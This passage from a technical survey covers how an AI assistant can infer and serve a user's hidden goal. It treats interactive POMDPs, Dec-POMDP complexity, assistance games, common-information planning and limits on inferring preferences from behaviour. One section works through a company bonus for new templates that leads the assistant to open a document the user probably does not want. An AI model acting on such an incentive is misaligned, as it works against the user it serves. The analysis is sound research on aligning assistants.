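The 0.425 in the top row is 0.5 × 0.85, the probability that the tiger is on the left and j has heard it correctly. After hearing a growl from the left, i multiplies the two "left" rows by 0.85 and the two "right" rows by 0.15, then rescales the results to add up to 1. A belief about the world would contain only the resulting probability of 0.85 that the tiger is on the left. The joint belief also gives a probability of 0.745 that j thinks the tiger is on the left.

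Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi compare this with an ordinary POMDP that treats j as noise. In that model, j opens each door with probability 0.1 and listens with probability 0.8 at every step, whatever has happened. In their three-step game, i at first knows nothing about j's belief. After i has heard one growl from the left and no creak, the interactive model gives probabilities of 0.009 that j opens the left door, 0.966 that j listens and 0.025 that j opens the right door. Agent i can therefore be much surer than in the noise model that the tiger will stay put and that a second growl will add to the evidence from the first.

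With one step left, the two models are worth the same to i. With two steps left, the interactive model is worth more, because i can allow for j behaving differently on the last move. With three, i also gains from tracking j's belief. But in this example i knows exactly what j's rewards are and how well j hears, and j always chooses the best action. An assistant will seldom know a user that well, and users don't always choose the best action, so the comparison gives little idea of how much an assistant would gain from the interactive model.

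### Beliefs about beliefs

Agent j has a belief about the tiger but none about i. If j also models i, then i needs a belief about j's belief about i, and so on without end. In the office, a user may likewise stop clicking because they expect the assistant to open the right file. To interpret the pause correctly, the assistant needs a belief about what the user believes about the assistant. Garrido-Merchán concludes from this regress that games of this kind have no finite sufficient statistic in general.

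With unlimited nesting, an agent can only approximate the belief update. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi also describe a limit in principle, because an agent that acted perfectly would have to model how the other agent models it. This self-reference leads to an impossibility much like the halting problem, in which no program can tell for every program whether it will ever stop.

They cut off the regress at a fixed depth and build the models from the bottom up:

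- At level 0, an agent has a belief about the physical state only and treats the other agent as noise. This is an ordinary POMDP.
- At level 1, it has a belief about the physical state and about level-0 models of the other agent.
- At level 2, it also considers level-1 models of the other agent, and higher levels continue in the same way.

Solving the level-0 problems gives the action probabilities needed to solve the level-1 problems, and so on. If the agent considers at most M models at each level, solving a level-l problem requires solving about Mˡ POMDPs. With ten models, this is about ten POMDPs at level 1 and a thousand at level 3.

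Because of the cut-off, an agent may mispredict another that reasons more deeply. A level-1 assistant can predict users who treat it as part of the program, but not users who have learned that pausing produces a blank document and pause on purpose to get one. Those users are predicting the assistant, so it needs level 2 to predict them.

Theory of mind is the ability to infer what others want, believe and feel. In *Operationalizing Theories of Theory of Mind*, Gurney, Marsella and colleagues (2021) count beliefs about beliefs among the minimal requirements for an AI helper with this ability. For example, a helper that explains a technical term may need to estimate how strongly the reader believes the explanation is accurate. They base this argument on what a helper has to do and don't measure how much each extra level of beliefs about beliefs improves its help. In PsychSim, the simulation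 platform they describe, an agent usually has simpler models of others than of itself. Designers leave out variables that hardly affect the agent's own rewards, and make the predicted choices slightly random to allow for the resulting errors.

### When "belief" means a set of possible states

Chatterjee and Doyen (2011), in *Partial-Observation Stochastic Games*, prove that strategies based on belief alone can fail. This does not contradict the sufficiency results above, because their "belief" is the set of states the game might currently be in, without any probabilities. Their games are also adversarial, so player 1's strategy for reaching a target state has to work against everything player 2 could do. Player 1 may aim to reach the target with probability 1, or only with some probability above 0.

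In one example, player 2 secretly chooses between two states. Player 1 cannot tell them apart and has two actions, a and b. If player 1's strategy depends only on the set of possible states and doesn't use chance, it has to play the same action whenever it faces this set. If that action is a, player 2 can prevent player 1 from ever reaching the target by choosing the right state at the start. Player 1 can win by alternating between a and b, but that requires remembering more than the set.

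If player 1's strategy doesn't use chance, the set of possible states may not be enough to reach the target, whether the aim is to do so with probability 1 or with probability above 0. If player 1 picks actions at random and can see which action was picked, the set is enough to reach the target with probability 1 whenever any strategy of this kind can. If player 1 can't see which action was picked, the set may again not be enough for that aim. Reaching the target with probability above 0 takes no memory when player 1 may use chance, since it can pick among all its actions at random.

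In games without chance, against an opponent who sees everything, the memory player 1 needs can grow exponentially with the size of the game. If the opponent also sees only part of the game, it can grow like a tower of exponentials (2 to the power of 2 to the power of 2, and so on). Chatterjee and Doyen also found, to their surprise, that player 1 can need more memory when it sees everything and only the opponent's view is limited. Seeing more lets player 1 win from more positions, but the strategies that win from them are harder to carry out.

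If a designer wants a guarantee that holds for every possible user but will not say how likely each kind of user is, the assistant may have to remember more than which goals are still possible, such as which suggestions it has already made. An assistant with a correct joint belief does not have this problem, because its belief includes the probabilities that a set of possible goals leaves out.

### The cost of choosing both policies

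So far, the assistant has taken the user's policy, or at least a list of candidate policies, as given. A designer might instead look for the best pair of policies for the assistant and user, for example to find a convention that users can learn. If both agents share a reward, this means solving a Dec-POMDP.

Garrido-Merchán illustrates this with two rescuers. A victim is behind the left or the right door with equal probability. Each rescuer gets a private signal that is correct with probability 0.8, then chooses a door without talking to the other. They score 10 if both find the victim and −10 if both enter the empty room, and they lose points if they split up. If splitting up loses them 2 points, the best policy for both is to follow their signals, which scores 5.36 on average. If it loses them 20, following the signals averages −0.4, and they do better by agreeing on one door in advance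 and ignoring their signals, which averages 0.

Suppose the penalty is 20 and the two rescuers have agreed on the right-hand door. If one rescuer's signal points left, that rescuer believes with probability 0.8 that the victim is on the left. The rescuer should still go right, because going left alone loses 20, while going right loses only 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6 on average. With a penalty of 2, the belief about the victim would be the same, but the rescuer should go left if the other rescuer follows their own signal.

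Each rescuer has only four possible policies, so a designer can check all sixteen pairs. But an agent with three actions and two observations that acts for ten steps can face 1,023 different observation sequences, counting the empty one at the start. Its policy has to give an action for each sequence, so this one agent has 3¹⁰²³ possible policies, a number with 489 digits.

*The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2013) proves that nobody can avoid this difficulty in general. The results in the table hold when there are fewer steps than states. A "complete" problem is among the hardest in its class.

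| Model | Complexity | Exact solution in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| MDP | P-complete | polynomial time |
| POMDP | PSPACE-complete | exponential time with known algorithms |
| Dec-POMDP with two or more agents | NEXP-complete | certainly more than polynomial time, most likely doubly exponential |

PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate (polynomial) amount of memory. NEXP is, roughly, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in exponential time. Mathematicians have proved that no efficient algorithm can solve every Dec-POMDP, but nobody has ruled out one that solves every POMDP.

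The proof uses a tiling puzzle. Each agent learns one position in a grid and has to name a tile for it. The agents avoid a penalty only if their two tiles could belong to the same valid tiling. A single agent that saw both positions could match one tile to the other. Two agents that cannot communicate can be sure of avoiding the penalty only if both follow the same valid tiling of the entire grid. The grid can be exponentially larger than the description of the game.

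Goldsmith and Mundhenk's *Competition adds complexity* places games between two competing teams in an even harder class, NEXP with an NP oracle. If the number of steps is unlimited, even the shared-reward problem is undecidable, though an algorithm in *Policy Iteration for Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2014) gets within any chosen margin of the best value in finite time.

These are worst-case results, and many particular games are much easier. According to *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (2011), giving the agents a goal state to reach does not lower the complexity. The problem becomes easier if the agents' parts of the environment change independently, each agent's observations depend only on its own part, and their combined observations reveal the state. An assistant and a user who work on the same document don't meet these conditions.

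An assistant that takes the user's policy as given faces a POMDP instead, and it can keep that POMDP to a reasonable size if a few facts describe what the user remembers. Interactive POMDPs of a fixed depth are PSPACE-hard, like ordinary POMDPs, as long as the number of models per level is limited. The assistant then finds the best response to what it expects the user to do, which may be worse than the best way for the two to work together. Still, a best response is often the more realistic aim for an assistant. As Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi point out, the Dec-POMDP approach assumes that somebody computes both policies centrally and hands them out, but office workers have not agreed to follow a policy from the software company.

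### When both agents see the same signals

Most of these difficulties come from private observations. In a hidden stochastic game, no player sees the state, but all see every action and receive the same public signal about the state. *Hidden Stochastic Games and Limit Equilibrium Payoffs* (Renault and Ziliotto, 2018) gives the example of two firms that extract a natural resource from a common stock. Neither knows how much is left, but each sees what the other extracts.

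The players start with the same belief and apply Bayes' rule to the same evidence, so they always share one belief. They also have the same history, so neither has to guess the other's. The factor for the other player's policy in the joint update above is therefore the same for every state and cancels out, so the players can compute the shared belief without knowing each other's policies. Renault and Ziliotto treat this belief as the visible state of an equivalent stochastic game.

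The common belief removes the regress, but the game can still be hard to solve. Renault and Ziliotto construct a game with 13 states whose equilibria depend erratically on the discount factor. An equilibrium here is a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by deviating alone. For one choice of the game's parameters, each player's equilibrium payoff lies between 0.25 and 0.35 for some discount factors and between 0.65 and 0.75 for others, and discount factors of both kinds occur arbitrarily close to 1.

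*Approximating the Uniform Value in Hidden Stochastic Games with Doeblin Condition* (Chatterjee, Lurie and colleagues, 2026) studies games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Such games may have no long-run value that both players can guarantee, and even when they do, no algorithm can approximate it in every case. The paper proves that the value exists and that an algorithm can approximate it if the players' common belief tends to end up near one fixed belief, wherever it started and however the game goes. Even then, no algorithm can compute the value exactly.

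The office assistant and its user don't share a belief about the goal, since the user knows it and the assistant doesn't. They could share one about facts hidden from both, such as whether a colleague has moved last year's report, but only if both take in the same signals, and the user may not read a message on the screen. If every user noticed the hint about the archive, the goal would be the only hidden part of the user's history, and a belief about the goal would be enough again.

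## How to reduce the game to a problem that can be solved

The general game can be solved exactly only in very small cases, so a designer has to simplify it. The designer also has to decide what counts as a solution. Gori and colleagues point out that when two agents have separate rewards, the solution could be the pair of policies with the highest total reward, a pair that gives both agents similar rewards, or an equilibrium.

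Gori and colleagues sort the possible simplifications by which of the two policies the designer already knows.

| | Assistant's policy known | Assistant's policy unknown |
|---|---|---|
| **User's policy known** | simulate and evaluate the system | design the assistant (MDP or POMDP) |
| **User's policy unknown** | model the user (MDP or POMDP) | find both policies together (Dec-POMDP or POSG) |

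A designer who knows both the user's policy and the assistant's can simulate the interaction and has nothing left to solve. A designer who knows only the assistant's policy can work out how a person would best use the assistant, for example how a typist would adapt to autocorrect. A designer who knows only the user's policy still has to design an assistant for that user. The problem is the full game only when both policies are unknown.

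Alternating between the two single-agent problems generally does not find the best pair of policies, as Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis (2012) warn in *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing*. This method finds the best assistant for the current user, then the best user policy for that assistant, and repeats until neither changes. Suppose the two rescuers from the previous section lose 20 points if they split up, and both follow their own signals. Neither can do better by changing policy alone, so the alternation stops at an average of −0.4, although agreeing on a door in advance would average 0.

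### Fixing the user's policy

*A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) assumes that the user's policy is known. In its hidden-goal MDP, the assistant sees the state of the world and everything the user does, but not the user's goal, which stays the same throughout the task. User and assistant take turns. The user's policy π_U(a | s, g) gives the probability of each action a in state s under goal g. The policy doesn't have to be good, but it depends only on the current state and goal, so the basic model doesn't fit a user who remembers a hint that has since disappeared.

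The only hidden fact is the goal, so the assistant's belief is a list of probabilities, one per goal, which it updates after each user action as in the office example. Fern and colleagues prove that this problem is still PSPACE-complete, like a general POMDP, even if every action has a predictable effect. General POMDPs with predictable effects are probably easier, since they are only NP-complete. The difference comes from the user, whose random choices reintroduce uncertainty. The proof relies on strange tasks in which the user's actions reveal almost nothing about the goal until it is too late to help, whereas someone looking for a folder usually reveals the goal much sooner.

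Fern and colleagues therefore look at tasks where simple rules work well. Before each user action, the assistant offers one action, such as a shortcut to a folder. The user accepts whenever it suits their goal, and a wrong offer carries no penalty. Finding an exact solution is still PSPACE-hard in the worst case, but a short-sighted rule comes close to optimal. Under this rule, the assistant keeps a list of the goals that fit everything the user has done so far and offers the action that suits the largest share of them, weighted by their starting probabilities.

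The assistant always offers the action that suits the goals with the largest combined probability, so each rejected offer at least halves the total probability of the goals on the list. If the offered action suits goals with at least half of the total, the rejection rules out all of those goals. If it suits goals with less than half, the action the user chooses instead also suits goals with less than half, and only those goals stay on the list.

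With 1,024 equally likely folders, the user therefore rejects at most ten offers, however long the task takes. In general, the expected number of rejections is at most the entropy of the starting probabilities,

−Σ P(g) log₂ P(g)

which is never more than the base-2 logarithm of the number of goals. For some tasks with 1,024 goals, no assistant can average fewer than five rejections, so the simple rule is within a factor of two of the best possible there. If the assistant starts from the wrong probabilities, the bound rises by an amount that depends on how wrong they are.

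The guarantee depends on both conditions. A list of suggested folders at the edge of the screen roughly meets them, but opening an unwanted document, which has a value of −20, does not. If the user overlooks a correct suggestion, the assistant permanently removes the true goal from its list.

Twelve computer science students tested the approach in a game where they fetched objects from a grid of 49 squares with doors between them. The assistant could open one door before each move. It used a less strict rule than the one above, weighting the value of each action by the current belief, and it updated its model of the user after each task. Two versions saved 55% and 51% of the actions the best unaided route required. Opening doors at random would have saved 25%, and an assistant that knew the goal would have saved 78%. Inferring the goal therefore gave roughly half the improvement over random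 help that knowing it would have given.

In simulations based on the students' behaviour, looking up to three steps ahead raised the saving from 54% to 62% and the computing time per decision from 0.03 to 2.6 seconds. The game suited the method because opening the wrong door carried no penalty. The assistant could not ask questions in any of the experiments.

If users change their behavior because of the assistant, the fixed policy no longer describes them. The designer can detect this by checking how well the model predicts users' clicks. If its predictions were accurate on old records but get worse after release, that suggests users have adapted to the assistant.

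### Sharing the reward and hiding only the goal

Users sometimes choose an action partly to inform the assistant. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) allows for this by treating the user as a second decision-maker. In its model, which later papers call an assistance game, the user and the assistant share a reward, but only the user knows the goal θ. Both agents see the state and each other's actions, and know the initial probability of each goal.

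In their example, a user wants paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, where θ can be anything from 0 to 1. The user first makes two items. The assistant then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each.

Suppose θ is 0.49. Working alone, the user would make two staples, worth 1.02, because one of each is worth only 1. But an assistant that sees two staples will make 90 more, worth 45.9. If it sees one of each, it will make 50 of each, worth 50. The user should therefore give up 0.02 now to gain 4.1 later. Making one of each is best when the total value, 51, is more than both 92θ and 92(1 − θ), which is true for θ between about 0.45 and 0.55.

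We can find the best pair of policies by imagining a coordinator who sees everything that both agents see, but not the goal. At each step, the coordinator gives the assistant an action and gives the user a rule, such as "open the archive if you want the old report and the template if you want a new one". The user, who knows the goal, then applies the rule. The coordinator is a single agent with incomplete information, so its problem is a POMDP. The agents don't need a real coordinator, because each can compute the instructions from what they both see.

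If there are |S| world states and |Θ| goals, this POMDP has only |S| · |Θ| hidden states. A similar reduction of a general Dec-POMDP would also have to include each agent's private history.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that some optimal pair of policies depends on the past only through the current state and the assistant's belief. The user's best action can therefore depend on that belief as well as on the state and the goal. The user can work out the belief from the starting probabilities, the agreed rules and the actions so far.

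Recent papers differ on this point. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) cites the 2016 paper for the claim that some optimal user policy needs only the state and the goal. The 2016 result also includes the belief, as does *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*.

A small example shows why the assistant's belief matters. Suppose an office worker needs ten documents in a row, either all old or all new, and the screen looks the same at the start of each search. One click takes one extra unit of effort but reveals that the user wants old documents. The best plan is to make this click once, because the assistant then knows the goal. A policy based only on the screen and the goal can't distinguish the first search from the later ones, so the user would make the click every time, never, or at random each time. Leaving the belief out may still be a reasonable way to model real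 users, who may not keep track of what an assistant believes.

The POMDP has few states, but the coordinator has many options at each step, because a rule specifies a user action for every goal. With five user actions and ten goals, there are 5¹⁰ rules, nearly ten million. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) gives an algorithm that avoids searching through them. Once the algorithm has a plan for how the assistant will respond to each user action, it can directly calculate the user's best action under each goal, so it needs to search only over what the assistant does.

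The test was a cooking task in which only the user knows the recipe. With two ingredients, the standard exact method took 4.4 seconds for two possible recipes and 395 seconds for three, and it ran out of memory for four. The new method took 0.3 seconds for six. It can also allow for users who make mistakes, as long as the probability of each action depends on how good that action is, given the assistant's plan.

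In the same task, the pair does worse when the user doesn't teach. In simulations with three ingredients and four recipes, the pair made the right dish more than 90% of the time if the user chose actions with the assistant's learning in mind. This fell to about 70% if the user acted as if alone, and to about 40% if the user also made mistakes. Malik and colleagues found some signs of teaching in a pilot study with real people, but describe it as very preliminary.

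An assistant that expects the user to teach it may mistake ordinary behaviour for a message. In one solution to the cooking task, a user who wants a sandwich signals this by doing nothing for a turn. A user who pauses to answer the phone would send the same signal. The underlying problem, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge, is that their reduction finds the best pair of policies, but a designer can program only the assistant.

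### Planning on what both agents know

The idea of a coordinator comes from control theory, where Nayyar and colleagues developed it for any number of agents who share an objective and part of their histories. The coordinator knows only the common information, which every agent has and remembers. For each agent, it chooses a rule that turns that agent's private information into an action. Each agent can then act optimally using only its private information and a belief, computed from the common information, about the state and everyone's private information.

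In the smallest example, two agents each see one shared signal and one private signal, then choose between two actions. Every signal has two possible values. A policy must specify an action for each of the four combinations of signals, so each agent has 2⁴ = 16 possible policies, and there are 256 pairs of policies. The coordinator can treat the two values of the shared signal separately. For each value, an agent has only four possible rules for choosing an action from its private signal. That makes 16 pairs of rules per value, or 32 pairs to check in total.

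This approach covers cases that an assistance game leaves out. The office assistant may have private information of its own, such as the location of the archive, and the user may or may not have noticed a hint. But the amount of private information has to stay small, because the number of possible rules grows very quickly with it. A user with three possible actions, two possible goals and one hint to notice or miss has 3⁴ = 81 possible rules at each step. With ten such hints, there are 3¹⁰²⁴ rules even for a single goal.

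Agents can keep their private histories short by regularly sharing what they have seen and done. If they share everything every five steps, no private history has to cover more than five steps. In the office, the assistant could occasionally ask what the user has already tried, though this works fully only if the user remembers and reports everything.

This works only if the designer chooses both policies. An arbitrary user policy might react to any detail of the common history, such as the order of two clicks whose evidence cancels out. The assistant would then have to remember that detail to predict the user. When the designer chooses both policies, both agents can ignore such details without doing worse.

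The method fails if the user and the assistant don't actually share the information it treats as common. If the user hasn't read a message that the assistant counts as shared, the two agents follow incompatible instructions. To the assistant, the user may seem to be ignoring what is on the screen.

### When one action can settle the goal

Even with these reductions, planning takes a lot of computation. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, from July 2026, describes games in which the user can reveal the goal with a single action, so no long-term planning under uncertainty is needed.

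In one example, a user and a robot are building one of two shapes, and two blocks are already stacked. The first shape needs two more blocks at the side, and the second needs one at the side and one on top. The user places a block, and then the robot places the last one.

Suppose the robot assumes that the user acts as if alone. A user who wants the first shape has to place a block at the side, while a user who wants the second can start with either block and does each half of the time. If b is the robot's initial belief in the first shape, its belief after seeing a block at the side is

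b / (b + (1 − b)/2) = 2b / (1 + b)

With b = 0.2, this is only 0.33, so the robot puts the last block on top and completes the wrong shape. Whenever b is below 1/3, a user who wants the first shape cannot get it, whatever they choose.

The paper's method avoids this by going through four models in turn:

1. A user acts as if alone.
2. A robot interprets actions as coming from that user and usually, but not always, chooses its best response.
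3. A second user chooses actions with that robot in mind. If this user wants the second shape, they place the top block first, because this rules out the first shape.
4. A second robot expects this second user. It takes a block at the side as certain evidence for the first shape.

The last two models form an optimal pair if every goal has an action that identifies it and using that action doesn't reduce the user's reward. An action can identify only one goal, so the user needs at least as many actions as there are goals. The paperclip game doesn't qualify, because the signal reduces the user's reward by 0.02. The algorithm checks these conditions, and its running time grows in proportion to the product of the numbers of goals, user actions and assistant actions.

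The proof assumes a user who always chooses the better action, even if the advantage is tiny. The paper tests the method only in calculations for the block example. With people who don't know the signals, the method can do worse than the simpler robot. Suppose b = 0.2 is the correct probability of the first shape, and half of the users who want the second shape start at the side. The robot that expects signals builds the right shape only 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 60% of the time. The simpler robot always completes the second shape and is right 80% of the time. The signals help only if more than three quarters of the users who want the second shape place the top block first.

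The paper argues that this kind of robot is still better because it responds more strongly to what the user does. This helps users who have learned the signals, because they can get either shape regardless of the robot's initial belief. The simpler robot may be safer for a first-time user.

### Learning to cooperate over many rounds

The user and the assistant could also learn to work together instead of following policies from a designer. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, July 2026) studies a game with T rounds. In each round, the user has a goal and takes an action, the assistant sees the action and responds, and both receive the same reward between 0 and 1. The assistant sees the reward but never the goal. Goals can change between rounds, but not in response to what the agents do.

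The paper compares the agents' total reward with that of the best fixed pair of policies in hindsight. With ten goals and five actions per agent, there are 5¹⁵ possible pairs, about 30 billion, but the learning algorithms still run in polynomial time. Over T rounds, they guarantee at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the best pair's reward, minus a shortfall that grows roughly like T^(3/4). If the agents agree beforehand on a code that lets the user send the assistant a new policy through a series of actions, the shortfall grows only like T^(1/2). In both cases, the shortfall per round shrinks towards zero as T grows.

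The 63% comes from diminishing returns. A new combination of user action and assistant response adds less value when the existing ones already serve most goals well. Efficient algorithms can reach 63% of the best possible value in problems of this kind. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share here unless RP = NP, which would mean that fast randomised algorithms exist for a large class of problems that seem to have none. To coordinate, the user rarely changes policy, and the assistant adapts quickly when they do.

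The guarantee is weak for short interactions. With five actions per agent, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the first shortfall is about 25 · T^(3/4), which exceeds the highest possible total reward, T, until about round 390,000. The real shortfall may be smaller, since the paper notes that the bound's dependence on the number of actions may be too pessimistic.

A bigger obstacle is that the user also has to follow a particular algorithm that keeps recalculating policies for both agents, which real users won't do. The office assistant also doesn't see the user's reward and would have to estimate it, for instance from whether the user keeps a document open. The result is more useful for two cooperating programs, or as a measure of how hard the learning problem is, than for building an office assistant.

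### Choosing a simplification

The choice depends mainly on how users react to the assistant and on what each agent keeps private.

| Situation | Suitable simplification |
|---|---|
| Users have stable habits, and the designer has records of them | fix the user's policy and solve a POMDP |
| Wrong suggestions cost almost nothing | fix the user's policy and use the short-sighted rule |
| Users choose actions to inform the assistant, and only the goal is private | solve an assistance game |
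| Every goal has its own free signal, and users know the signals | use the one-round method |
| Both agents have a little private information and share the rest | plan on common information |
| Two programs cooperate many times and see the reward each time | let both learn |
| User and assistant want different things | keep separate rewards |

A fixed user policy is the sensible starting point for the office assistant. The company can estimate the policy from records, and people who open a document program don't usually think about what the assistant learns from their clicks. If users later begin to click or pause to steer the assistant, the designer can switch to an assistance game.

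Methods that rely on a shared reward fail when the two agents have different rewards. Suppose the software company earns money from templates and adds 25 to the assistant's reward whenever the assistant starts a new document. If the assistant assigns a probability of 0.80 to the user wanting the old report, the user's values are 4 for opening the old report, −14 for starting a new document and 9 for asking a question. With the bonus, the assistant's values are 4, 11 and 9, so it starts a new document that the user probably doesn't want. No shared reward can represent this, because it would rank the options the same way for both agents.

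If the user's policy is fixed, the designer can still solve a POMDP using the assistant's own reward. This predicts what the assistant will do, but the result no longer meets Gori and colleagues' definition of assistance. A fixed policy also becomes less plausible, because a user who notices the bias has a reason to hide their goal or mislead the assistant. A coordinator can't help either, because the agents may gain by ignoring its instructions. The designer then has to look for an equilibrium of the full game, the hard problem these simplifications were meant to avoid.

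Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this with the principal-agent problem in economics, where an employer tries to design incentives for an employee who has aims of their own. Unlike the employer, a software company decides what the assistant's reward is, so it can remove the bonus for templates. Where the difference is deliberate, as with the drone coach, the company can ask users whether they want long-term skill to count and include it in a shared reward if they do.

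## How to infer what the user wants

An assistant that takes the user's policy as given still has to know what that policy is. The office example simply assumed a user model with two numbers: users open the folder "Reports" with probability 0.8 if they want the old report and 0.3 if they want a new one. Bayes' rule inverts such a model to infer the goal:

P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) · P(goal)

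P(goal) is the belief before the user has done anything. P(actions | goal) comes from the user model, so the accuracy of the calculation depends on that model. Researchers call the method inverse planning if the model assumes that people plan towards a goal, and inverse reinforcement learning if the unknown is a whole reward function.

### Three kinds of user model

The most common model assumes that users tend to choose better actions but sometimes slip. A Boltzmann-rational user with goal g chooses action a in state s with probability

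π_U(a | s, g) ∝ exp(β Q_g(s, a))

Here Q_g(s, a) is the value of the action to a user with that goal, and β measures how reliably the user picks the better action. If β is 0, every action is equally likely. When β is large, the user almost always picks the best one.

Suppose the user can either open "Reports" or click somewhere else. Opening the folder is worth 1.39 more than the alternative to a user who wants the old report, and 0.85 less to a user who wants a new one. With β = 1, the formula gives the same probabilities of opening the folder as before, 0.8 and 0.3. Changing β changes how strongly the same clicks count as evidence, as the table shows for a starting belief of 0.6 that the user wants the old report.

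| β | P(open folder), old report | P(open folder), new report | Belief after one such click | Belief after four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.72 | 0.92 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.987 |
| 2 | 0.94 | 0.16 | 0.90 | 0.9995 |

With the earlier threshold of 0.967 for acting without asking, an assistant that assumes β = 2 opens last year's report after two clicks, while one that assumes β = 0.5 needs six. The designer's guess at β therefore affects how soon the assistant acts.

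The formula needs no recordings of users, which makes it convenient for new programs. But it treats mistakes as random, and people's mistakes often follow a pattern. It also leaves out learning. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* that a Boltzmann-rational user with a fixed β never gets better at the task, so they separately assume that the user's estimates of the rewards improve over time.

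A designer who has recordings of users can instead train a model to imitate their behaviour, which is called behaviour cloning. The model picks up habits that a formula wouldn't predict. But the user's goal in each recording has to be known, and the model becomes unreliable in situations that the recordings don't cover.

A simple way to combine the two approaches is to multiply the frequency of each action in the recordings by exp(β Q_g(s, a)) and rescale the results to sum to 1. Suppose the recordings show that 90% of users open "Reports" first, out of habit. With β = 1, the combined model gives this click a probability of 0.97 for users who want the old report and 0.79 for users who want a new one. The click then raises the belief that the user wants the old report only from 0.60 to 0.65, because most users open "Reports" first whichever report they want.

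### Why behaviour alone cannot separate goals from mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that the assistant can't learn both the goal and the user's typical mistakes from behaviour alone. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the person's skill, biases and errors. An observer sees only the resulting policy p(R).

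For every policy and every reward function, some planner maps the reward function to the policy. This is true because a planner can ignore the reward and always produce the observed policy. For example, several pairs of planner and reward function fit a user who always clicks on the template.

| What the user wants | How the user chooses |
|---|---|
| a new report | picks the best click |
| anything but a new report | picks the worst click |
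| nothing in particular | clicks on the template by reflex |
| to click on the template, for its own sake | picks whatever is most rewarding right now |

All four predict the same clicks in every situation, so watching the user for longer doesn't help. In this respect the problem is worse than the better-known ambiguities in inferring rewards. An observer can ignore whether every reward has been doubled, because doubling changes no decision, and can resolve most of the other ambiguities by watching a rational person in enough different situations. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review of methods from economics and computer science, calls the inference problem ill-posed because many reward parameters produce the same behaviour.

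When theories fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description, and argue that this favours the wrong answers. Any planner and reward function that fit the person's behaviour together produce the policy, so a program for the pair can't be much shorter than one for the policy alone. The reflex explanation is close to that minimum because it contains little besides the policy. A realistic account also has to specify the person's goals and the size of each bias, which takes a longer program. Reversing both the planner and the reward adds only a few symbols, so we can't use simplicity to tell a goal from its opposite either.

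This argument is partly informal, because its result depends on what counts as a reasonable programming language and on the conjecture that the realistic account is more complex. The basic theorem doesn't depend on either assumption.

Their poker example shows how extra knowledge helps. Alice has a full house and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and think, based on his confident manner, that he has the better hand. The two goals are opposites here, but both lead her to call. Someone who could look inside Alice's head might see whether she was calculating card probabilities or studying Bob. Her friends could also tell from how she behaves at other times, but only because they already assume a good deal about how people pursue money and love.

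Armstrong and Mindermann call such starting points normative assumptions. The designer has to supply them because they can't be learned from observation. Boltzmann rationality with a fixed β is one example, and a short list of possible goals is another. The office assistant considers only two goals and assumes that users don't systematically click on what they don't want, which rules out all but the first row of the table. Asking the user doesn't avoid the problem in principle, because an answer is also behaviour, but it relies on a milder assumption, that people usually answer such questions truthfully.

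The choice of assumption also determines how much an assistant can learn. Abdel Sadek and colleagues study a user who is still finding out which actions are best. If the assistant assumes only that the user's average loss from choosing badly shrinks towards zero, it can find good actions by predicting that the user's last action is best. In the simplest setting, the total loss from following these predictions is at most 1 more than the user's own. But the assistant can't find out how much better one action is than another. For every prediction method, there is a user for whom the errors in the estimated rewards never die down.

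If the user converges to Boltzmann-rational behaviour with a known β, the assistant can recover these differences too. The formula gives

Q(a) − Q(b) = (1/β) · ln(π_U(a) / π_U(b))

so a user who chooses a over b four times out of five values it 1.39 more if β is 1, and 0.69 more if β is 2. The user's slips reveal how strong the preference is, which a user who never slipped would not reveal. But frequencies determine only β times the difference in value. Without knowing β, the assistant can't tell a careless user with a strong preference from a careful user with a weak one.

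Users may also seem careless because they have no preference between the options. If one template has the better layout and another the better charts, a user who can't rank them may choose one on Monday and the other on Tuesday. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) proves that people forced to choose between options they can't compare will appear irrational. It also proves that if the user is only boundedly rational, an assistant won't reliably leave decisions to the user unless it represents its uncertainty about the user's preferences instead of relying on a single best estimate.

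Adjusting the goal can't always make up for a wrong assumption about how people choose. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) simulates a driver who notices only some of the obstacles on a road. It then fits a model that assumes the driver notices every obstacle, adjusting the rewards, the randomness and the weight of future rewards. In one simple scene, even the best fit fails to capture the driver's behavior. This is compatible with the theorem above, because for every goal there is some planner that fits the behavior, but there may be no goal that fits once the designer has fixed the planner.

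### A building game with more than 10^400 goals

Until recently, researchers had tested assistance games only with short lists of goals, usually about ten. Laidlaw and colleagues built a much larger game in Minecraft, where a user and an assistant build a house together. Only the user sees the plan of the house. They build in a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 locations, each holding either air or one of nine kinds of block. Both gain 1 point for each correct change to a block and lose 1 point for each incorrect one. There are more than 10^400 possible houses and over 20,000 actions, though only a few of the actions are possible at any moment.

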